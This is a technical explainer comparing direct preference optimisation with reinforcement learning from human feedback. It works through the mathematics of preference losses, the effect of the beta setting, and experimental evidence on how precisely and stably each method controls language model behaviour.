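# Direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning: controlling language models with binary preference feedback

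## Binary preference feedback and the two ways of training on it

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. By then the model has learned grammar and many facts by predicting text from a very large corpus, but nothing in the corpus marks which of its possible outputs its developers want. So developers show people, or sometimes another AI model, two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards answers like the preferred one. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF trains a separate network to score answers, then has the language model write new answers and learn from their scores. DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains the language model directly on the judgements with a single supervised loss,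 without a separate scoring network.

### What a comparison records

Nathan Lambert gives an example of a binary comparison in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. A user asks for the capital of France. One answer is the single word "Paris", and the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The rater picks the longer answer. The dataset then stores the comparison as the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

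The record does not include how much better the chosen answer was, or why. The rater may have liked the history, or may just like longer answers. The record also doesn't show whether either answer was good, since raters can prefer one of two bad answers. And it covers only the two answers the rater compared, out of all those the model might have given.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use two imaginary pairs of answers to show that binary feedback doesn't record the strength of a preference. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the same answer in each pair, and the dataset would record each choice as one win.

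Raters can often report more than a binary choice. Anthropic's early preference work used an eight-point scale, so that raters could mark a preference as slight or strong. But Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such grades to chosen and rejected before training. The binary form is therefore partly a convention of the training methods, which were developed around a statistical model of two-way choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) complains that most current methods largely ignore the strength of a preference, even though more and more datasets record it.

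A thumbs-up is also binary, but it applies to a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, distinguish approving of an answer from preferring it to another. A user who saw only the one-word answer from the Paris pair might well give it a thumbs-up, since it is correct and to the point, yet that answer is marked as rejected in the comparison. In some of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable example, but this assumes that the rejected answer was bad and not merely worse than the other.

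### From comparisons to scores

Raters also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF well known. The labellers, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, so a single comparison is better seen as a noisy observation than as a fact about the two answers.

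The usual way to handle the noise is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y1 beats y2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the longer Paris answer has a reward of 2 and the shorter one a reward of 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives the longer answer a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, chance of being preferred. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give an even chance. The calculation can also start from how often raters agree and estimate the reward gap. Suppose every pair in the InstructGPT data had the same gap, though they surely did not. Two independent raters would then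 agree 72.6% of the time if each had about an 84% chance of picking the better answer, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in score matter here. Rewards of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 1, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point that separates good answers from bad ones. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that one can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy.

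The model also measures the importance of a difference by how often raters agree on it, so a big gap means that they nearly always agree. This fails for Whitfill and Slocum's spelling error, which hardly matters but produces near-unanimous choices. They also object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to observe. A neural network has to estimate it by pooling evidence from similar pairs.

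### The RLHF pipeline

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a prompt. RLHF changes that distribution in stages, which InstructGPT illustrates.

OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate good examples. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the training set covered some 13,000 prompts. All later training started from the resulting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the policy.

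Next came the comparisons. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from one sitting. This dataset covered 33,000 prompts. From it the team trained a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimises

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

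averaged over the pairs, so the loss falls as the network scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. This is just the Bradley-Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, against 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. A score that misses more than a quarter of individual judgements may sound poor, but the labellers themselves disagreed about as often.

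In the last stage the policy received 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. It wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm named PPO adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − beta × KL(policy, reference model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models are identical. Beta sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

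Suppose the two Paris answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each half the time, and the reward model scores the longer answer 1 and the shorter one 0. A policy that gives the longer answer 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the reference model, and a policy that always gives it has one of about 0.69. Each policy's total is its average reward minus beta times its KL divergence. With beta at 1, the total is 0.50 for the reference model, 0.53 for the 90% policy and 0.31 for the policy that always gives the longer answer, so the partial shift is the best of the three. With beta at 0.1, the totals are 0.50, 0.86 and 0.93, so always giving the longer answer is best.

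Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from drifting towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, where high scores are unreliable, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The pipeline worked well enough to become the standard approach in the field. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the pipeline is also complex, because a developer has to train several networks and generate text throughout the final stage. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could also be unstable, which is partly why OpenAI used one with 6 billion.

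### Direct preference optimisation, offline and online

DPO uses the same comparisons, reference model and Bradley-Terry assumption, and has the same objective, but it drops the reward model and the loop of writing and scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model, can replace the reward model, so a developer can train the policy on the stored pairs much as they would train a classifier. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert describes this as merging two of RLHF's three parts into one loss.

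Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of answers collected before training. RLHF with PPO is online because it trains on answers the current policy has just written. A reward model judges these new answers, since human raters could not keep up. Comparing standard DPO with PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers.

The DPO loss can be used in both offline and online training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a copy of the model to generate answers for training, and vary how many updates the policy goes through before the copy is synchronised with it. Training is offline if the copy is never synchronised, fully online if it is synchronised after every update, and semi-online in between. The DPO loss works with any of these schedules, provided that a reward model or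 an automatic checker can pick winners among the new answers. In their experiments, online DPO did about as well as GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares answers within a group, and both clearly beat offline DPO.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) had already reported a clear advantage for online methods, and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data alone could convincingly explain it. Some claims about "DPO versus RLHF" are probably about offline versus online training instead.

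### Measuring control and stability

Control here means that the intended behaviour appears, that its strength can be set, and that other behaviour does not change. Each part can be measured. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts and placed each request and each result in a space whose dimensions were attributes such as reading difficulty, formality and length. They divided the steering error, which is the distance between request and result, into miscalibration and side effects. If a user wants a text slightly harder to read and gets one that is much harder, the error is miscalibration. If the text also becomes more formal, which the user did not request, that is a side effect. The best Llama model they tested had a median side-effect score of 0.718, on a scale where 0 means that all the movement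 was in the requested direction and 1 that none of it was. Reinforcement learning reduced the steering error, but side effects persisted.

How strongly a method controls a model should be tested at more than one setting. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it writes. Steering differs from DPO and RLHF, but the same way of measuring can be used for them. The researchers increased each method's strength step by step and recorded how clearly the target behaviour showed and how much language quality, general ability and safety had changed from the unaltered model on the same prompts. Target behaviour and side effects generally increased together. A method can therefore look more powerful than its rival only because it was run at a higher setting.

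Rafailov and colleagues used a similar idea in 2023, when they plotted the reward each method reached against its KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence is a convenient but crude measure of side effects, because it counts harmless changes, such as a new way of phrasing a greeting, along with harmful ones, such as a lost ability to translate. This distinction mattered for InstructGPT, which RLHF made worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tests despite a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into training.

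Training is stable if runs do not collapse, give similar results with different seeds, and tolerate imperfect settings. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples. Repeatability across seeds gets the least attention of the three, but the evidence suggests that it deserves more. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for a larger model, changing the seed mattered more than any change of data or recipe in the study. Confirming the largest effect there, of 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs per condition. Across three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but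 the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. If researchers compare DPO and PPO using one run of each, they can easily mistake the effect of the seed for a difference between the methods.

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a test of how well each method tolerates changes in beta, using a model that had to answer in a strict format. Offline DPO began to break the format at low beta, while online GRPO kept to it every time, even with beta at zero. This is the opposite of what DPO's reputation suggests, though the comparison was not quite even, because GRPO's reward explicitly penalised format errors and DPO had only its stored pairs to learn from.

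That reputation goes back to the 2023 paper, which opens with the difficulty of achieving "precise control" over language models, describes RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure", and presents DPO as a stable, lightweight alternative. Ethayarajh and colleagues also call RLHF slow and "quite unstable in practice". The 2023 paper tested DPO on three tasks (film-review sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue) with models of at most 6 billion parameters. It left open how DPO would behave at larger scale, on unfamiliar prompts and under over-optimisation. More recently, Lambert wrote that DPO is a path to a good model "but not to the best model". How far has DPO delivered precise control without RLHF's instability?

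## How direct preference optimisation turns a comparison into a model update

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF maximises in its last stage, which is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference model. RLHF approaches the maximum by trial and error, but a formula gives the best policy for any given reward. Nobody can use this formula directly, because one of its terms is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this term cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and they based DPO on that observation.

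### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt. Let policy(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and r(y) its reward. KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so both parts of the objective fit inside one average, which training should make as large as possible:

average of [ r(y) − beta × log( policy(y) / ref(y) ) ]

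Dividing by beta and flipping the sign gives a quantity to make as small as possible:

average of [ log( policy(y) / ref(y) ) − r(y) / beta ]

Since r(y) / beta is the logarithm of exp( r(y) / beta ), it can move inside the other logarithm:

average of log( policy(y) / [ ref(y) × exp( r(y) / beta ) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in square brackets, which is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up according to its reward. The catch, as Lambert explains, is that the scaled values don't add up to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total solves this. The total is the partition function, Z:

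Z = sum over all answers y of ref(y) × exp( r(y) / beta )

The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence, between the policy and the rescaled reference model, minus log Z. Changing the policy does not change Z, which depends only on the prompt, the reference model, the reward and beta. That leaves the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is the rescaled reference model:

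best policy(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y) / beta ) / Z

We can check this with the two Paris answers. The reference model gave each answer half the time, and the longer one had a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. With beta at 1, the scaled values are 1.359 and 0.5, Z is 1.859, and the best policy gives the longer answer 73% of the time. This policy's reward minus penalty is 0.62, higher than the 0.53 for the policy that gave the longer answer 90% of the time.

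Z is quick to compute when there are only two possible answers, but a language model builds its answers from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe the set of possible answers as "finite but combinatorially large". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token answers has 470 digits, and computing Z exactly requires the reward of every one. Z can be estimated by averaging over answers sampled from the reference model, but the estimate is unreliable. With beta at 0.1, an answer whose reward is one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much in the sum, so a few rare, excellent answers can make up most of Z without appearing in the sample. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation even with a reward model already available.

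### Solving for the reward

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(y) = beta × log( best policy(y) / ref(y) ) + beta × log Z

An answer's reward is high, then, if the best policy gives it much more often than the reference model does. Z is still there, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so beta × log Z is the same number for both, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

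P(y1 beats y2) = sigmoid( beta × log( best policy(y1) / ref(y1) ) − beta × log( best policy(y2) / ref(y2) ) )

The sum over all possible answers cancels out, leaving four probabilities, two for each answer. A language model can compute each of them easily.

Z cancels only when the loss compares a pair of answers. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares losses by what they are designed to match. A loss that matches the rewards of single answers requires Z. A loss that matches the difference between two rewards does not, but that difference must be supplied as a number. A loss built on preferences requires only a record of which answer was preferred.

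Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward this way doesn't restrict the rewards DPO can learn, as long as the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt makes no difference, so rewards can be grouped into families whose members differ only by such constants. Each family has exactly one member for which Z equals 1, and so log Z is zero, and this is the member DPO learns. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two answers, though few people use that version.

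### The loss, and one pair worked through

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, because nobody has the true reward. DPO puts the policy in training in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the raters' recorded choices as well as possible. The score that the policy gives to an answer in this way is its implicit reward:

implicit reward(y) = beta × log( policy(y) / ref(y) )

The loss for one pair is

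−log sigmoid( implicit reward(chosen) − implicit reward(rejected) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. RLHF trains its reward model with the same loss, except that the scores come from a separate network. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, warns against a common misreading, that DPO dispenses with reward learning. DPO does fit a reward model, and the policy is that model.

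Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04, with beta at 0.1. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that the chosen answer wins is 50%. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Every pair starts at this value, whichever answer the reference model favours. Some training steps later, the policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.03 and the rejected one 0.01:

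| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Log of the ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Rejected | 0.04 | 0.01 | −1.386 | −0.139 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.179. The sigmoid of 0.179 is 0.545, so the loss has fallen to about 0.608. Most of the gap comes from the rejected answer, whose probability fell by 75%, while the chosen answer's probability rose by 50%.

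The policy has gone from giving the chosen answer half as often as the rejected one to giving it three times as often. This sixfold change raises the predicted chance of winning to only 54.5%. To predict 73%, the ratio would have to change by a factor of about 22,000 (less with a larger beta). This is less extreme than it sounds, because real answers are long. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). For a 200-token answer, making each token about 5% more likely multiplies the answer's probability by roughly that factor.

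The loss depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities changes from the reference model. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same loss as 0.03 and 0.01, so the loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. It can also fall while the rejected answer remains more likely than the chosen one, as it would at 0.03 and 0.04. Because of this second possibility, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make equivalence with RLHF depend on the quality of the reference model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define an accuracy measure that matches this loss. It measures how often the policy has raised the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. They add that a high value does not show that the policy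 writes better answers.

### The gradient and its weight

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. That direction is the negative of the gradient, and for one DPO pair it is

beta × w × [ gradient of log policy(chosen) − gradient of log policy(rejected) ]

where

w = sigmoid( implicit reward(rejected) − implicit reward(chosen) )

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer. The weight w scales both terms. It is the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rater would have picked the rejected answer instead.

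In the worked example w starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.455. If the implicit reward of the rejected answer were 3 points above that of the chosen one, w would be 0.95, and if it were 3 points below, w would be 0.05. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence on training, while those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. This is a drawback when labels are noisy, because a pair in which the rater clicked the wrong answer gets a large weight if the policy ranks it sensibly.

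Rafailov and colleagues also tried removing the weight, so that training raised the log-probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones at a constant rate. They kept this method as a baseline for film-review sentiment but dropped it from the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output there was generally meaningless. Given a Reddit post about a new relationship, for example, the model wrote "girl" followed by a long string of "when".

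They blame unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, which is consistent with the mathematics. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a constant push can keep making the rejected answer less likely while the loss keeps improving. Rejected answers also share most of their words and grammar with good ones, so the push can easily damage good answers too. In DPO, the push weakens as the gap grows. However, the experiment removes more than the emphasis on misranked pairs. The reference model appears in the DPO gradient only through w, so without w nothing ties the policy to its starting point.

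### A training step

Each training step begins with a batch of stored pairs, 64 in the default settings of the 2023 paper. The training program feeds the policy the prompt followed by the chosen answer, reads the probability of each token in the answer, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. It does the same for the rejected answer, then repeats the process for both answers with the reference model. Each pair yields four log-probabilities. In the worked example, they are −3.51 and −4.61 from the policy and −3.91 and −3.22 from the reference model.

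The policy's two values differ by 1.10 and the reference model's by −0.69. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives 1.79, and multiplying by beta gives the 0.179 from before. The program computes the loss from this number, in about four lines of code, and updates the policy's parameters but not the reference model's.

The policy never writes an answer during this process. This saves time because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can score all the tokens of an existing answer in one pass. The reference model's values never change, so a developer can compute them once for the whole dataset, store them, and train without keeping the reference model in memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

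The derivation gives less guidance on two practical choices, the reference model and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Ideally the stored answers come from the reference model, but public datasets often contain answers from some other model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no access to the model behind a dataset, they reduced the mismatch by first fine-tuning their own model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference. They reported good results in 2023 with "virtually no tuning", at a learning rate of one millionth. Although DPO was simple to implement, in Lambert's account others needed until about the autumn of that year to find data and settings that worked, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

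### What equivalence with RLHF depends on

The derivation gives DPO and RLHF the same solution only if raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, both methods optimise exactly, the data is adequate, and the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards. Any of these conditions can fail in practice, and later papers state them more fully than the original did. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both methods reach the best policy in an ideal setting of this kind. Su and colleagues argue that, even in the ideal case, DPO's target is not the policy in the closed-form formula.

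**Bradley-Terry preferences.** Giving each answer a single score limits which combinations of preferences are possible. If answer A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, both reward gaps are 1, so A must beat C by a gap of 2, or 88% of the time. If raters pick A over C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even though they are consistent with the order A, B, C. Wills and colleagues turn this into a general test using log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For any three answers, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. In the example they sum to 1. A larger network or more data cannot fix this, because the mismatch comes from the assumption that every answer has a single score.

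Pooling different people's judgements makes such failures likely, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption unreasonable for pooled data. For example, if there are three equal groups of raters, one might rank the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, but in the combined data A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. If each pair is equally common, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts a tie for every pair. RLHF has the same problem as DPO, since the usual reward model relies on the same formula.

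Shi and colleagues define exact optimisation as having infinite preference data and no statistical or computational error. Real runs stop after a limited number of approximate steps, and DPO and reinforcement learning take different routes at different speeds even towards the same solution. In the 2023 paper's sentiment experiment, DPO earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. If PPO had optimised that reward exactly, no method could have earned more at the same KL divergence. The result is evidence that DPO is a good optimiser in practice, but it also means that the two methods were not equivalent in that experiment.

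Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every answer that any policy might give. Online RLHF needs the data to cover only the answers that policies close to the reference model might give, because it measures KL divergence on answers the policy has just generated and can penalise drift from the reference model wherever it happens. DPO has no such check. In the worked example, the policy gives the two stored answers a total probability of 0.04, and the loss on the pair is the same however the policy divides the remaining 0.96 among all other answers.

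Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline methods have the same set of optimal solutions, regardless of coverage or the amount of data, if policies and reward models are equally expressive. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but they ask whether the solution is good, while the theorem is about whether the two methods agree with each other. With little data, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, so two methods with the same set of optimal solutions may still produce different policies.

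**Equal expressive power.** The original derivation allows the policy to be any probability distribution. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and answers, so it can't change the probability of one answer without affecting others. The reward model and policy can also differ in size, as they did for InstructGPT. Whether direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning does better then depends on which of the two models is too limited to represent what it needs to learn.

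Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use a small example to show how DPO can fail when the policy is limited. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by giving each a third of the time and has a single adjustable parameter. Raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises the parameter, and the second answer, the best of the three, becomes less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited comparisons and no labelling errors. The proof relies on a large beta, and no real model has just one parameter, but the same problem can arise when a policy cannot adjust every answer's probability independently. RLHF with a reward model that had learned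 the three rewards correctly would have lowered the parameter.

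## How precisely the strength of a behaviour can be set

A developer who trains a model to be more polite usually cares how much more polite it becomes. In DPO, the main setting that controls this is beta. Under the ideal conditions assumed in the derivation, a short formula gives beta's effect exactly.

### What beta does to the odds

The best policy scales each answer's reference probability by exp( r / beta ) and divides by Z. Dividing the chosen answer's probability by the rejected answer's removes Z and gives the odds between the two:

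odds = reference odds × exp( ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) / beta )

In the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential of the reward gap equals p / (1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. So

odds = reference odds × ( p / (1 − p) )^(1 / beta)

If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the odds of preferring it, p / (1 − p), are 4. With beta at 1, training multiplies the reference odds by 4. With beta at 0.5 the factor is 4 squared, or 16, and with beta at 0.1 it is 4 to the tenth power, or about a million. Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

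If raters prefer one answer four to one and the reference model gives both answers equally often, a beta of 1 trains the model to favour that answer four to one as well. Smaller values of beta strengthen the preference, until the model gives the majority's answer almost every time. When beta is 0.1, even a 55% majority multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 7.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole trait if raters prefer every polite answer to every curt one with the same probability p. Suppose p is 80% and the reference model is polite in 20% of its answers. Training with a beta of 1 would make it polite 50% of the time, a beta of 0.5 would make it polite 80% of the time, and a beta of 0.1 would make it polite almost always. A developer who wanted 75% of answers to be polite would need a beta of about 0.56, but can calculate this only by knowing p. If p were actually 70%,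 the same beta would make the model polite only 53% of the time.

In practice, developers try several values of beta and compare the results. Lambert considers beta in many ways easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but adds that the best value depends on the model and the data. He also calls DPO's final KL divergence static, because the dataset and beta together fix one solution and training moves directly towards it. Online methods instead apply the KL penalty to each newly sampled answer, and some runs adjust the penalty's weight during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. This lets developers set a target for the divergence directly, whereas with DPO they set beta and measure the divergence afterwards.

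### When every label agrees

The formula gives no finite value when all raters prefer the same answer, because p is then 1 and p / (1 − p) is infinite, as is any positive power of it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the best policy would then never give the rejected answer, however heavily the developer weighs the KL penalty. For example, a beta of 100 would have the same effect as a beta of 0.01.

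Raters often look unanimous when the sample is small. If 80% of all raters would prefer an answer, three raters will all pick it about half the time. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so nearly every pair in them looks unanimous. For such a pair, widening the gap between the implicit rewards always lowers the DPO loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

A real network can't fit every pair separately, since similar pairs may have opposite labels. Developers can also stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF has further protection. Its reward model would also need infinite scores to fit unanimous labels perfectly, but developers regularise it, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

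They trace the problem to the use of log-odds. Raising the share of raters who prefer an answer from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and so does raising it from 95% to 98.7%, so the objective values both improvements equally. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), uses the share itself, which can't exceed 1. For one pair the IPO loss is

( h − 1 / (2 × beta) )²

where h is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has changed the odds of chosen over rejected. The loss is zero when h reaches the target, and it rises again if h overshoots. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5, which means multiplying the odds by about 148.

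Conservative DPO keeps the original loss but, as Lambert explains, assumes that some fraction of the labels are wrong. If the developer assumes 10%, the loss for a pair is 0.9 times the usual DPO loss plus 0.1 times the loss with the two answers swapped. This combined loss is lowest when the policy predicts a 90% chance that the chosen answer wins, instead of 100%.

For a prompt with just two possible answers, ideal training with beta at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the chosen answer by these factors:

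| Raters who prefer the chosen answer | DPO | Conservative DPO, assuming 10% errors | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 25 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 1 million | about 35,000 | 20 |
| 100% | no limit | about 3.5 billion | 148 |

Conservative DPO makes the last factor finite, but at this beta it is still so large that the policy would almost never give the rejected answer. IPO changes the odds far less. This is partly because beta weighs a different quantity in IPO, and a developer who wanted a stronger effect could choose a smaller value. More importantly, beta in IPO still limits the change when the labels are unanimous.

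IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that training therefore pushes too hard on pairs where the chosen answer is barely better and too little on pairs where it is much better. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking of the two answers. For example, if the reference model gives the rejected answer 1,000 times as often as the chosen one, a policy with zero IPO loss at beta 0.1 still gives the rejected answer about 7 times as often.

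*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) takes another approach to unreliable labels, training the policy to match a reward model's scores. Because nobody knows which reward model is right, training maximises the worst-case improvement across a family of plausible ones. The drawback is that the developer needs reward models again.

### The film-review experiment

The main evidence that DPO gives precise control comes from the 2023 paper's sentiment task, where Rafailov and colleagues could measure both the behaviour and the drift. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb film review, which the policy had to continue in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and used the classifier to rank them. This gave six pairs per prompt,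 or 150,000 pairs.

They then made 22 training runs of DPO, PPO and simpler baselines. The DPO runs used betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and the PPO runs used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Every 100 training steps, they measured the policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference model on test prompts. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It still beat PPO trained on the true reward after the researchers normalised the rewards and tuned the settings to improve PPO.

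The labels in this experiment had no noise, because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always preferred. In theory, beta should have no effect when labels are unanimous, yet DPO reached high rewards with little drift. One likely reason is that the results include measurements from early in each run, long before the policy could have fitted every label perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can get a lot of positive sentiment with little drift, but not that a developer who picks a beta can predict where the policy will end up.

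GPT-2-large dates from 2019 and has fewer than a billion parameters. Positive sentiment is also easy to recognise from a few words. The experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises well, but much weaker evidence about traits such as factual accuracy, where two answers can look alike and raters can be wrong. The researchers measured side effects only by KL divergence, which is a crude measure.

### What the pairs specify

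Beta affects how far the policy moves, and the preference pairs determine the direction. The labels don't specify which trait the developer has in mind, so the model learns from whatever differs between the chosen and rejected answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count.

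In one experiment, researchers took 16,384 training examples whose prompts requested bold sections, and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with an exact number of sections. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer answers with three sections to answers with two. This raised its average on test prompts from 5.9 sections to 81.1, although both two and three are below the original average. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-section answers instead lowered the average to 4.4.

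Two control runs show that the difference within the pairs caused this. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that answers with two sections were preferred to answers with three, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers in a pair had three sections, the average hardly changed, at 6.1. DPO therefore shifted the behaviour in the intended direction very reliably, but the effect was far stronger than anything in the data. In one example, the number of sections rose from 5 to 89 and nearly every word was in bold, which made the answer almost unreadable.

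The pairs recorded only that three sections were better than two, so they set no upper limit. A developer who wanted exactly three would also need pairs in which three sections are preferred to four, which this experiment did not include. The result probably exaggerates the overshoot a little, because the researchers chose the learning rate and beta by performance on a validation set, where better performance presumably meant more sections. Supervised fine-tuning came closer to the number of sections in its examples when they had two or three, but it also overshot when they had nine, averaging 24.6.

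All the test prompts also contained the request for bold sections, so the experiment can't show whether the trained model would put headings throughout its answers to prompts without it.

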